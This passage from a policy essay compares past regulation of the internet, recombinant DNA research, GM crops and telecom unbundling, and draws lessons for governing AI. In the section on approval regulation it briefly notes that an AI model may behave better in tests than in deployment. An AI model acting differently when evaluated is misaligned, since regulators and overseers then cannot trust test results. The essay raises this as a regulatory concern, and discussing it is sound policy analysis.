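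A similar policy applied to equipment. AT&T's tariff had banned customers from attaching any device that the company hadn't supplied. The FCC struck down that ban in 1968, in a case about the Carterfone, which connected telephones to mobile radios. In 1975 it adopted technical standards that let customers plug any certified device, including a modem from any manufacturer, into an ordinary phone line without AT&T's permission. Oxman, an FCC lawyer writing about the agency's record, thinks the internet probably couldn't have developed otherwise. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, says more modestly that the FCC's actions may not have invented the internet but contributed to its success.

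### A temporary exemption that lasted

The FCC also had to decide what online services would pay to use the phone network. Long-distance companies paid the local phone companies at both ends of a call a charge for every minute. In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced service providers, which included online services, from these access charges. They could rent phone lines at a flat monthly rate, like any other business, and paid nothing extra for incoming calls.

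The exemption let internet providers charge a flat rate, because their costs did not rise with every minute a customer spent online. If the access charge had been one cent a minute, for example, a household online for an hour a day would have cost its provider $18 a month, out of a typical subscription of about $20. Next TV's *Dial-Up 'Subsidy'* puts the actual saving to providers at $5 billion to $7 billion a year and credits it with making possible the unlimited plan of America Online (AOL), the largest dial-up company.

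Customers also needed a cheap way to reach the provider. *The Economic Geography of Internet Infrastructure in the United States* (Greenstein, 2004) explains that short local calls were free in virtually every state, so providers set up numbers close to their customers. In Britain, callers paid by the minute even if their provider charged a flat fee. Oxman reports that American internet providers took in more than $15 billion in 1998, compared with $4 billion for all of Europe. Britain is the closest this history has to a control case, but the comparison is rough because British providers also paid far more for leased lines and competition among carriers was weaker. Metered calls therefore probably explain only part of the gap.

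The FCC meant the exemption to be temporary, to spare young businesses a sudden jump in costs. In 1987 it proposed to end the exemption, as it had already done for companies that resold telephone service. Most local phone companies and some state officials argued that telephone users were subsidising data users. Online companies replied that their industry was too new to bear the charges. The FCC dropped the proposal in *In the Matter of Amendments of Part 69* (1988) because it decided that the industry was changing too fast for it to act. Phone companies were about to open their networks further under new FCC rules, and a court had just let the largest of them into parts of the information business. The FCC also closed the proceeding, because it thought that a pending proposal would add to the uncertainty.

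Eleven years later, Oxman wrote that the exemption was not at risk. The industry had kept changing, so the reason for delay remained, and no expiry date forced the FCC to reconsider the exemption.

The exemption also had drawbacks. The National Regulatory Research Institute (1998), a research body for state utility regulators, called it a preference, comparable to a tax break, that influenced which networks companies built and who would win in the market. The institute thought the exemption made the old voice network so cheap for internet traffic that it was, to some unknown extent, delaying the move to faster networks designed for data. On that view, the government was subsidizing one way of getting online, not simply staying out of the market.

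### Restraint becomes official policy

Congress and the White House adopted restraint as a general policy for the internet only after the FCC's arrangements had been in place for more than a decade. Section 230, which Congress passed in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, dealt with a problem that two courts had created. One had excused the online service CompuServe from a libel claim because it did not screen what it carried. In 1995 another had held that a rival, Prodigy, could be sued as a publisher because it did screen its users' messages. A company therefore took on more legal risk by screening. Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post, and protects services that remove material in good faith. Federal criminal law and copyright law still apply.

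The second statement of policy was *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the Clinton administration issued in July 1997. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. It warned that business models were changing so quickly that rules, especially those tied to a particular technology, would probably be out of date by the time governments enacted them. It opposed new taxes on internet commerce, and in 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which temporarily banned some of them. A presidential directive told federal agencies to follow the framework's principles.

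The White House's support for light regulation had exceptions. It wanted strong international copyright protection, predictable contract law, and action against fraud. On electronic payments, it preferred to monitor experiments case by case for the time being, but accepted that government might later have to protect consumers and the safety of the system.

Winter and Bullock contrast this restraint with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Record companies feared that new digital tape recorders would let people make perfect copies of music. Congress required manufacturers to build in a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies, and to pay royalties on each recorder and blank tape. In return, the record companies gave up the right to sue people for private copying. The law covered machines designed or marketed mainly for copying music, which left out the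 personal computer. By the late 1990s people were copying music on computers that had no copy controls and earned no royalties. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that a portable MP3 player, the Rio, also fell outside the law because it took its files from a computer's hard drive.

This is good evidence against writing detailed rules based on one generation of machines, but weaker evidence against acting early, because Computer I failed in much the same way. The FCC began work on a replacement five years after adopting Computer I, whereas Congress never rewrote the definition in the 1992 law. The FCC's second attempt did better partly because it could learn from the first, and partly because an agency can revise its own rules without a new statute.

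### From thousands of providers to a handful

The number of internet providers in North America grew from 45 in a 1992 handbook to 4,167 in a trade magazine's directory of January 1998. The counts come from different publishers, but the growth is far too large for that to explain it. Greenstein reports that by 1998 more than 92 per cent of Americans could reach at least seven providers with a short local call, and fewer than 5 per cent could reach none. AOL was already the largest by far, with over 18 million members worldwide, but providers with a few hundred customers could cover their costs.

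Households had fewer internet providers to choose from after the move to broadband. The Benton Institute's *More Than a Third of Americans* (2025) summarises FCC data for December 2023. Of 2,106 companies selling fixed broadband to homes, only 10 covered at least 5 per cent of the population. About 66 per cent of households had two or more providers offering the FCC's standard speed of 100 megabits per second for downloads and 20 for uploads. Another 29 per cent had only one such provider, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Report*, and 5 per cent had none. At close to a gigabit per second, only 7 per cent had a choice of provider.

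Although the market is concentrated, the price of internet access fell by about 20 per cent in real terms between 2010 and 2023. In nominal terms it rose by about 9 per cent, while prices in general rose by about 35 per cent. The FCC, using data to June 2025, reports faster speeds, lower prices and stronger competition.

Google handled nearly 90 per cent of American search queries by 2020. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, which it bought in 2012, and WhatsApp, which it bought in 2014. More than three billion people use at least one of its apps every day. Meta competes with YouTube and TikTok for people's time, so its share of the social media market depends on how one defines that market.

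### Did restraint cause either result?

The timing of the boom rules out some explanations. More than 3,000 internet providers were already in business in 1996, so the 1997 framework can't have created them. Section 230 was only months old at that point. The access-charge exemption dated from 1983, more than ten years before the surge, so it can't explain the timing. Other events fit better. The National Science Foundation, the government agency that ran the internet's main network, opened it to commercial use from about 1992, and University of Illinois students released the web browser Mosaic in 1993.

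Greenstein says that the FCC's rules were written for earlier services, not to encourage the internet, and that the FCC extended them to internet providers almost unnoticed. He also stresses the role of standardised personal computers, free local calls and the science foundation's subsidies to universities, which trained the first generation of users. *Understanding Why Universal Service Obligations May Be Unnecessary*, Downes and Greenstein's study of the market in autumn 1998, found that entry costs were remarkably low. The rules are best understood as allowing growth that other things had triggered. A per-minute charge or an AT&T veto over modems could have stopped much of that growth.

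In the United States, dial-up providers rented lines from phone companies that had to serve them on equal terms, whereas the cable and phone companies that sold broadband owned the wires and usually sold the internet access too. In early 1999 the FCC declined to regulate cable internet, reasoning that it should not interfere with a new market. In 2002 and 2005 it classed cable and then telephone broadband as information services, the successor to the enhanced category. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, points out that regulators had invented the category to keep dominant phone companies from using their networks to control data services, but it ended up freeing the carriers' own internet service from non-discrimination duties.

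This sequence suggests that losing equal access led to fewer choices, but the cost of building broadband networks could explain the decline instead. Dial-up ran on telephone wires that customers had already paid for, while broadband required companies to upgrade or replace those wires at great expense. Such high fixed costs limit the number of suppliers with or without an access rule. A 1996 requirement that local phone companies lease parts of their networks to rivals further complicates the comparison.

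Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that Congress never regulated the markets for search, social media, browsers and app stores, which led to new levels of concentration, and that AI companies now rely on the same data and distribution channels. Khoo (2026), in *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, adds that protection from liability contributed to the "unbridled growth" of platforms.

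Section 230 probably did help platforms grow, since a site with millions of posts could not have checked them all. But it also helped small sites, which could less easily afford lawsuits. The weakness of this early choice was that Congress set no size limit or review date, so a rule written for message boards went on applying to companies with billions of users. Congress has made only one major change to narrow it, for sex trafficking in 2018, and courts have narrowed it more. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not protect companies from being sued. Masnick and Beadon object in *Section 230* that the law's main value lay in ending weak cases early.

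Light regulation in the United States can't fully explain Google's position in search, because Google has a similar share in Europe, where governments regulate data and platforms more heavily. The comparison is imperfect, though, because most European rules aimed at platforms came after Google was already dominant.

### The price of acting late

American antitrust law applied to Google throughout, so the search market is a test of whether general law can deal with problems after they appear. The Justice Department sued in October 2020. In August 2024 a judge found that Google had unlawfully monopolised search and search advertising, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Google had paid browser companies and phone makers to make its search engine the default, and the government argued that these payments kept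 competitors too small to improve their search engines.

The final judgment came in December 2025, more than five years after the suit was filed. It limits Google's default contracts to one year and requires Google to share its web index and some user data with qualified competitors (Sharma, *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, 2026). The judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed in February (Bloomberg, *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal*, 2026). In May, Google asked the appeals court to throw out the entire finding against it (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*, 2026).

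The judge was also cautious because generative AI had begun to change how people search while he was considering remedies, and he wrote of the need for "humility" in such a market. Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* treats this as evidence that markets move faster than courts. A regulator that acts late can therefore face Collingridge's dilemma again, because by the time it has evidence about the old market, a new one is forming that it knows little about.

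The government did worse in its case against Meta. The Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2020 over the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had allowed at the time. In November 2025 a judge ruled for Meta, because the commission had to prove that Meta was currently a monopolist, and TikTok and YouTube had become serious rivals. The ruling may show that the market corrected itself, or that the case came too late to test whether the purchases had done harm.

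### Net neutrality, revised by election

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or charging for priority. In 2014 a court ruled that the FCC could not impose these duties while it classified broadband as an information service. In 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, the modern term for basic service. It reversed that decision in 2017 and restored it in 2024. Each vote was three to two, with the president's party in the majority.

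None of these reversals followed a planned review, and each also depended on how much freedom the courts gave the agency. Judges upheld the 2015 classification and later the core of the 2017 one because the doctrine then in force required them to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in June 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, interpreted the statute itself, concluded that broadband is an information service, and struck down the 2024 rules. Unless the Supreme Court rules otherwise, only Congress can now restore the FCC's rules, although California and some other states have their own.

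Economists disagree about how the changes affected investment. In *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* (2017), George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, compared telecommunications with other industries. He estimated that in the five years after the FCC first floated reclassification in 2010, investment was 20 to 30 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Christopher Hooton's *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020) found that neither the 2010 nor the 2015 rule changes affected the industry's investment. *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2023), by Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues, used data from OECD countries and found that net neutrality rules reduced fibre investment by more than a fifth.

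Ford's result depends heavily on the industries he chose for comparison and on treating a proposal as a rule. The international study has many more cases, but countries choose whether to adopt net neutrality, and those that do may differ in other ways that affect investment. The null result for the United States is plausible because networks last for decades, and a company that expects the next administration to reverse a rule has little reason to change its plans. If companies reasoned this way, the American episodes are weaker evidence of what a stable rule would do than either side has claimed.

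### What one history can show

In the 1990s the United States regulated telephone lines but only lightly regulated online services, so the American record alone isn't enough to separate the effects of the two policies. Comparing the United States with Britain, and dial-up with broadband, helps a little, but other things differed in both cases too.

Using the early internet as a precedent also introduces a bias, because people remember the industries that prospered under light rules. In December 2000, three years after the framework for electronic commerce, President Clinton signed a law that kept most privately traded derivatives outside federal regulation. These included credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis judged that law a key turning point on the way to it. The Clinton administration took a similar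 approach to both industries, but advocates of restraint rarely cite derivatives. Regulatory successes are also easy to overlook, as with the rule that let people plug in their own modems, which worked so well that it now looks like an absence of regulation.

The FCC's rules for phone companies were in force throughout the early internet's growth, so early rules do not always smother a new industry. Markets that begin with open entry do not always stay competitive either, as Google's record shows.

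Internet providers could start small in the 1990s because phone companies had to sell them lines on equal terms. AI start-ups buy computing power from a few cloud companies that have no such general duty and often sell competing AI products. Regulating AI services lightly without placing similar duties on their suppliers would therefore be a different policy from the FCC's.

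## Did biotechnology's rules change as the evidence came in?

The FCC replaced Computer I because the rule had visibly failed, and it kept the access-charge exemption partly because nothing obliged it to look again. A regulator can instead commit in advance to revising a rule, which *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) calls planned adaptation. This requires the government to commit beforehand to re-examining the policy from scratch, and somebody to make a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-examination. An agency falls short if it rewrites a rule without studying its effects, or if it studies the effects but leaves the rule alone whatever the results.

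### Five programmes out of 32

McCray and colleagues collected 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules. They began with the reports that agencies filed after President George H. W. Bush ordered a government-wide review in 1992, asked lawyers and officials for further examples, and added general orders and statutes. They then checked whether each initiative had taken place and had changed anything of substance. More than half failed this test. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any agency had kept its promise. In other cases, officials had learned something but hadn't changed anything. For example, the highway safety agency had published studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no rule that had been adjusted because of them.

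The remaining five programmes covered air pollution standards, aircraft safety, the monitoring of medicines after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. The air pollution programme is the most developed. Congress requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. But the standard for airborne particles has moved from all suspended dust to particles under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5, as studies linked the smaller particles more strongly to illness. Congress also funded ten years of research to inform the coming reviews. Some of the six standards became stricter and others looser.

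Planned adaptation is rare partly because it suits almost nobody involved. Companies want rules they can plan around, even poor ones. Officials fear that reversing a decision will make them look weak, and they have little money for reopening old ones. In the most prominent cases, the pressure to revisit rules came from outside the agency, usually from Congress. McCray and colleagues also point out that a rule everyone regards as permanent discourages research, because nobody will fund evidence that no one plans to use.

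The survey was informal, so five is a minimum. It also left out a strong candidate, the American rules for recombinant DNA research, perhaps because they began as conditions on research grants rather than as regulations.

### A pause, a conference and a rulebook

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting DNA from one organism and joining it to the DNA of another, usually a bacterium, which then copies it every time it divides. Researchers first reported the technique in 1972. The year before, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes the telephone call in which the biologist Robert Pollack objected that *Escherichia coli*, the bacterium such work relied on, lives in the human gut.

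In July 1974 Berg and other prominent scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history of the episode, one kind would give bacteria types of drug resistance they did not already have, and the other would join the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. Nobody had evidence that either was dangerous. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

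About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume if each experiment had safeguards that matched its estimated risk. But they could hardly estimate the risk because, as Fredrickson observes, the answers would have to come from the same experiments they thought potentially hazardous. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. The new NIH committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules.

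The full NIH Guidelines followed in June 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes their two scales of containment. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment, which came out of Asilomar, meant using organisms that could barely survive outside the laboratory. Its lowest level, EK1, used a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12. At EK2 and EK3, researchers used strains they had weakened further, for instance by making them dependent on nutrients found only in the laboratory, and had to show the NIH data on the strains' survival. The Guidelines assigned each permitted kind of experiment a level on both scales and prohibited a few kinds.

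### Thirty months without a revision

Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, admits in his *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the NIH expected to revise the Guidelines often but set no procedure for doing so. He thought they clearly needed changing within six months, yet they stayed practically frozen for thirty months.

The molecular biologists who wrote the Guidelines had consulted too few experts on infectious disease, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic germ. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reviewed old and new information and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not convert it into a pathogen. Some of this information predated the Guidelines. Two British scientists had presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria,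 but the conference moved too fast for participants to absorb it.

The NIH published a draft revision in September 1977, held a hearing, published another draft in July 1978, held another hearing and answered 170 letters. It also defended itself in court against one lawsuit to stop all recombinant research and another to block an experiment it had designed to measure the risk. In that experiment, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. A judge ruled for the NIH in March 1978. The mice that ate the bacteria did not become infected, but the researchers published their results only in 1979, after the first revision was complete. That revision therefore relied more on consulting the right specialists than on new experiments.

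The delay had some benefit, because the long consultation forced the NIH to write down a procedure for future changes. Fredrickson thought the consultation also removed any grounds for complaining that the public had not been heard.

### How the rules loosened

The revised Guidelines of December 1978 lowered containment for most experiments and exempted those that seemed safest. According to the history *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, they also suggested that people who wanted special precautions should now have to justify them. Under the new procedure, anyone could propose an amendment. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a meeting of its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, the committee debated it in public and voted, and an official made the final decision. By Talbot's account, the NIH changed the Guidelines about every three months after that. Johnson (1982) gives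 the main steps in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, first exemptions, a procedure for amendments |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments; many researchers need notify only a local committee |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further organisms and less paperwork |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research using K-12 and a few other hosts |
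| April 1982 | A simplified text, still mandatory for institutions that receive NIH money |

About 80 per cent of all studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption freed most research in the field from the Guidelines five years after they were first issued. The National Academies later put the share of exempt experiments at nearly 90 per cent.

The relaxation of the Guidelines had limits. In 1981 two committee members, the biologists Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed making them a voluntary code. After months of argument, the committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival text that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. They are still mandatory there, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026). *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, a 2018 paper, notes that the NIH also extended the Guidelines to human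 gene therapy and to releases into the environment.

In the earlier worked example, the sunset rule beat waiting only if lawmakers usually dropped restrictions that proved unnecessary. Biotechnology regulators did drop such restrictions, without an expiry date. But nearly all the evidence on laboratory risk favoured relaxing the rules, and the researchers who judged it wanted to do the experiments, which made critics at the time distrust the change. The air pollution reviews are a better test of whether a planned process can act on unwelcome evidence, because they tightened some standards.

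### What made revision work

Three things seem to have mattered most. The first was a standing committee with a public procedure, so no one had to build a political coalition for each amendment. In 1978 the NIH enlarged the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, ethics and public health. Universities also had to put two outsiders on their local biosafety committees.

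The NIH could enforce its Guidelines without a statute because institutions that ignored them risked losing their grants. Other federal agencies applied the same rules to the research they funded. Because Congress hadn't written the rules, the NIH could change them by publishing a notice. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977. Some would have set up licensing, and one approach was a complete moratorium until someone had assessed the risk. None reached a vote of the full House or Senate. If one had passed, it might have written the assumptions of 1976 into law, as the Audio Home Recording Act did with the tape recorders of 1992.

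The grant conditions bound only grant recipients, so companies took part voluntarily. By 1983, fifty-one had registered their safety committees with the NIH. Several also asked permission to grow large batches of bacteria for products such as human insulin. One reason to cooperate was that Congress might act if they didn't. Fredrickson considered the NIH's limited ability to protect the trade secrets companies submitted a remaining weakness.

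The third advantage was that evidence could answer the question. Researchers could feed K-12 to animals or volunteers and see whether it survived, spread or caused disease. Because most of the field used that strain, an answer about K-12 settled the status of thousands of experiments at once. After 1979 the NIH ran a research programme on the remaining risks and regularly updated the programme's plan, which meets the second half of McCray and colleagues' definition.

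The NIH case differs from their findings in one respect. In all five of their programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were somewhat separate from those who changed the rules, whereas the NIH gave both tasks to one committee and was also the field's chief sponsor. This probably made revision faster, but it also made the results easier to distrust.

### Crops in America and Europe

Once companies began to sell the products of genetic engineering, grant conditions were no longer enough. In 1986 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided regulation among existing agencies under existing laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took food and medicines, the EPA took pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture took plants. The policy built on the agencies' experience with products of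 traditional breeding, so it required no new statute on gene technology.

An old law can cover a new technology by accident. The Department of Agriculture regulated modified plants under its power over plant pests, and its 1987 rule covered plants containing DNA from organisms on its list of pests. That included most early modified crops, because developers commonly inserted genes with a soil bacterium that causes plant tumours. Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA without leaving foreign DNA behind, so the rule did not cover some edited plants. In 2016 the department told a university researcher that a mushroom edited to resist browning fell outside the rule. It could decide this without considering whether the mushroom was risky.

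The department replaced its 1987 rule in May 2020. The new version exempted plants with certain single changes that conventional breeding could also produce, and reviewed others according to their traits. In December 2024 a federal court in California struck it down, which brought the old regulations back into force. The judge found that the department had not adequately explained some of its choices, including leaving its powers over noxious weeds out of the new rule. The department had taken 33 years to replace the 1987 rule, and the replacement lasted less than five, whereas the NIH had been amending its Guidelines every few months.

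In 1990 the European Community adopted Directive 90/220, which required consent before anyone released an organism made by genetic modification, whatever its traits. One national authority assessed each application, but other governments could object and force a collective decision. From October 1998 there were no new approvals because governments stopped supporting applications, although no law had suspended approvals. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with an imported sweetcorn. A World Trade Organization panel later found that the moratorium had caused undue delay.

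The law that replaced the 1990 directive was, on paper, much closer to planned adaptation. Directive 2001/18 limited consents to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops for unexpected effects, so that renewal decisions would draw on new evidence. The only modified crop that European farmers grow commercially is MON 810, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998. Monsanto had to apply to renew the consent, which it did in 2007, and the EU's food safety agency gave a favourable opinion in 2009. But the expiry date did not oblige governments to answer, and more than fifteen years after the application the EU had still not decided. The old consent stays valid until it does.

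Gene editing exposed the same weakness in Europe's rules as in those of the United States, but with the opposite result. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that plants made by the newer editing methods fell under the 2001 directive, so a small edit that could have arisen naturally needed the same approval as a gene from another species. The European Commission proposed separate rules for new genomic techniques in 2023. In December 2025, seven years after the judgment, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed on a text that treats plants with limited edits largely like conventional ones and keeps stricter rules for the rest. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides can't use the easier route. The member states and the Parliament still had to adopt the text formally.

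Both systems changed much more slowly than the NIH Guidelines. The American department could change its own rule but had to convince courts that its reasons were complete. Changing European law required agreement among governments that disagreed about whether they wanted the crops at all, a dispute that more evidence on safety could not settle.

### Did approval costs concentrate the seed industry?

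No regulator set out to determine the industry's structure when first planning how to regulate genetically modified crops, but critics of the rules say that approval costs did so by driving out small breeders.

Estimates of those costs differ widely. In a 2007 study, the economists Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes, Julian Alston and Kent Bradford put the cost of regulatory compliance for a new maize trait at roughly $6 million to $15 million. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall, working for the industry's trade association, surveyed the largest companies and put the cost of discovering, developing and registering a new trait at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. The $35 million figure covers approvals in more countries and comes from companies with an interest in showing that regulation is expensive, so it's best read as an upper estimate for the period.

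Either sum is a fixed cost, so it matters less to a company with a larger market. If a trait costs $35 million to approve and farmers plant it on 50 million acres a year for ten years, approval costs seven cents per acre, compared with $17.50 if they plant it on 200,000 acres a year. This helps explain why modified maize, soybeans and cotton are common while modified vegetables are scarce. It also gives a small company with a promising trait a good reason to sell it to a large one.

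The industry did consolidate. In the late 1990s Monsanto bought several seed companies, including DeKalb, and DuPont bought Pioneer, the leading seller of American maize seed. Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, and their seed business became Corteva. ChemChina bought Syngenta the same year, and Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018 after agreeing to sell much of its own seed business to BASF. In 2018–20 Bayer and Corteva together supplied about 72 per cent of the maize seed and 66 per cent of the soybean seed that American farmers planted, according to economists at the Department of Agriculture.

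Regulation can't fully explain the industry's consolidation, even on the industry's own figures. If approval made up $35 million of the $136 million cost of a trait, developing one without any regulation would still have cost about $100 million, which few small breeders could have paid. Patents are a strong rival explanation. In 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a living organism made in a laboratory could be patented. The US patent office extended ordinary patents to plants in 1985, and the court confirmed this in 2001. Companies needed both patented traits and excellent plant varieties to put them in, and when different companies owned the two, buying the other company was often simpler than licensing from it.

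Vegetable seed is a rough comparison, because few modified vegetables have gone through approval, and that business consolidated too. Seminis had grown through acquisitions into the world's largest vegetable seed company before Monsanto bought it in 2005. Pioneer was also dominant in maize before the first modified varieties went on sale. Approval costs probably narrowed the range of crops and traits that companies developed and gave small developers one more reason to sell, but patents and the fixed cost of research would have pushed the industry the same way. Nobody has a good estimate of how much each contributed.

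### What an approval system needs

Several proposals for AI would go further than the NIH Guidelines and copy the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the common core as approval regulation. A company must test its product and give the regulator the data, which the regulator can use to veto the next step, such as putting the product on sale. The company tests more carefully because approval depends on it, and the regulator can dictate how to test because it can withhold approval. A drug company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust because it has more products in development.

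This arrangement relies on conditions that the drug industry happens to meet. The regulator can identify the product, because a molecule stays the same, and the companies, which are few enough to manage. It knows most of the things that might go wrong, such as liver damage, and can count how often they happen in a large trial. It can also tell when a trial is taking place.

Frontier AI meets fewer of these conditions. Developers and customers can alter a model after release by training it further or connecting it to new tools, so it's unclear when a modified model becomes a new product that needs approval. A thief can also copy and run an unreleased model, so a veto at the point of sale may come too late, whereas a failed drug on a shelf threatens hardly anyone. The bigger gap is in testing, because AI may cause harms that nobody has thought of yet, and other harms have no record from which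 to calculate a probability. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models with the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

Testing has improved a good deal since Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, but their objection partly holds. A better test of a known danger, such as skill at hacking, still provides little evidence about a danger that no one is testing for. Drug regulation also falls short of its own standards. By 2013, companies had completed only 26 of 85 follow-up studies they had promised for drugs approved in 2008.

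The NIH record gives a more encouraging precedent than the FDA's in some respects. An AI regulator could copy the standing committee, the open procedure for amendments and the research programme that informed them. Funding would give it less leverage, since the leading AI companies pay for their own research. The K-12 result would be the hardest to repeat. Most AI experiments don't depend on a common host, so finding one model safe is weak evidence about the next, which may be more capable. Computing power is the closest thing to a shared input. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that cloud providers could detect large training runs, which would alert a regulator to a coming model but not show whether it was dangerous.

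Approval regulation and market structure affect each other. Carpenter and Ezell think, though they offer no proof, that approval regulation may work only in something like an oligopoly, where there are few enough firms to watch. In the seed industry, the cost of approval falls hardest on small firms. If, for illustration, approving a frontier model cost the same $35 million as approving a seed trait, it would add 3.5 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but it would be seven times the $5 million or so that DeepSeek reported for training V3. The fast followers that Goldstein and Salib rely on to keep the market competitive would bear most of the burden. Exempting them would have the same drawback as exempting small developers from reporting duties.

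Carpenter and Ezell recommend starting with lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and learning from them. American drug regulation began in 1906 with the power to remove products already on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this gradual approach has a flaw when the worst harms might be impossible to undo.

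When the NIH faced a similar problem in 1976, it let most experiments go ahead, with containment based on a guess about their risk, and banned the few that scientists feared most. In 1978 it replaced the ban with case-by-case permission, and several of those experiments still needed the director's approval long after work with E. coli K-12 was exempt from the rules. An AI regulator could similarly restrict a short list of irreversible steps, such as releasing the weights of a model known to be dangerous, and shorten the list if the fears proved groundless.

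## What happened when telecom rules depended on the state of competition?

Since the 1990s, American and European telecom regulators have imposed duties that are supposed to end when competition arrives. An AI regulator that imposed equal-terms duties once the number of leading developers fell to three would similarly be tying its rules to the state of competition. The telecom record shows how hard it is to define "enough competition", who ends up deciding, and what happens after the duties end.

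### A duty to lease the network

Before 1996 most American households could buy local telephone service from only one company, and many states protected that monopoly by law. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode those state laws. Few rivals could afford to run a second wire to every home, so the Act also required the established local companies, known as incumbents, to lease out parts of their networks separately at rates based on cost. This is called unbundling. A rival could lease the local loop, which is the wire to a customer's house, and connect it to its own equipment.

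Congress made incumbents' duty to lease parts of their networks depend on the state of the market. In deciding which parts the duty covered, the FCC had to consider whether access to proprietary parts was "necessary" to a rival, and whether lacking other parts would "impair" the rival's ability to offer service. The duty to lease a part should end once rivals could build it themselves or buy it elsewhere.

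The Act contained two more ways to lift rules. Every even-numbered year, the FCC had to review its telecom regulations and repeal any that "meaningful economic competition" had made unnecessary. It also had to stop applying a rule, or most parts of the statute, when customers no longer needed it for reasonable charges or other protection and dropping it served the public interest. Any carrier could petition for this relief, called forbearance, and the petition succeeded automatically unless the FCC denied it within a year, or about fifteen months with an extension.

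Inaction had kept the access-charge exemption in place, but under that deadline it could change the rules. In March 2006 the commissioners split two to two over a Verizon petition about broadband services for businesses, and Verizon got what it asked for because they had failed to act.

### Nine years to define "impair"

In August 1996 the FCC listed seven network elements that incumbents had to lease everywhere in the country. It treated a rival as impaired if going without an element would raise its costs or lower the quality of its service at all. It also let rivals lease all the elements together, so a company could sell local telephone service without owning any network.

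The Supreme Court rejected this reading of "impair" in January 1999, in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board*. Justice Scalia observed that an entrant whose profits fell from 100 per cent of its investment to 99 per cent could still provide its service. The FCC tried again that November, requiring that lack of access "materially" reduce a rival's ability to compete, and kept six of the seven elements.

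The D.C. Circuit struck down the second version in May 2002. It objected that the FCC had applied the duty to nearly every local market without considering how competitive each one was. The judges reasoned that newcomers in any industry start with higher costs, so the FCC had to look for costs connected to natural monopoly. They also faulted a rule that let rivals lease the high-frequency part of a phone line by itself to sell internet access, because the FCC had ignored competition from cable companies, which then led the broadband market.

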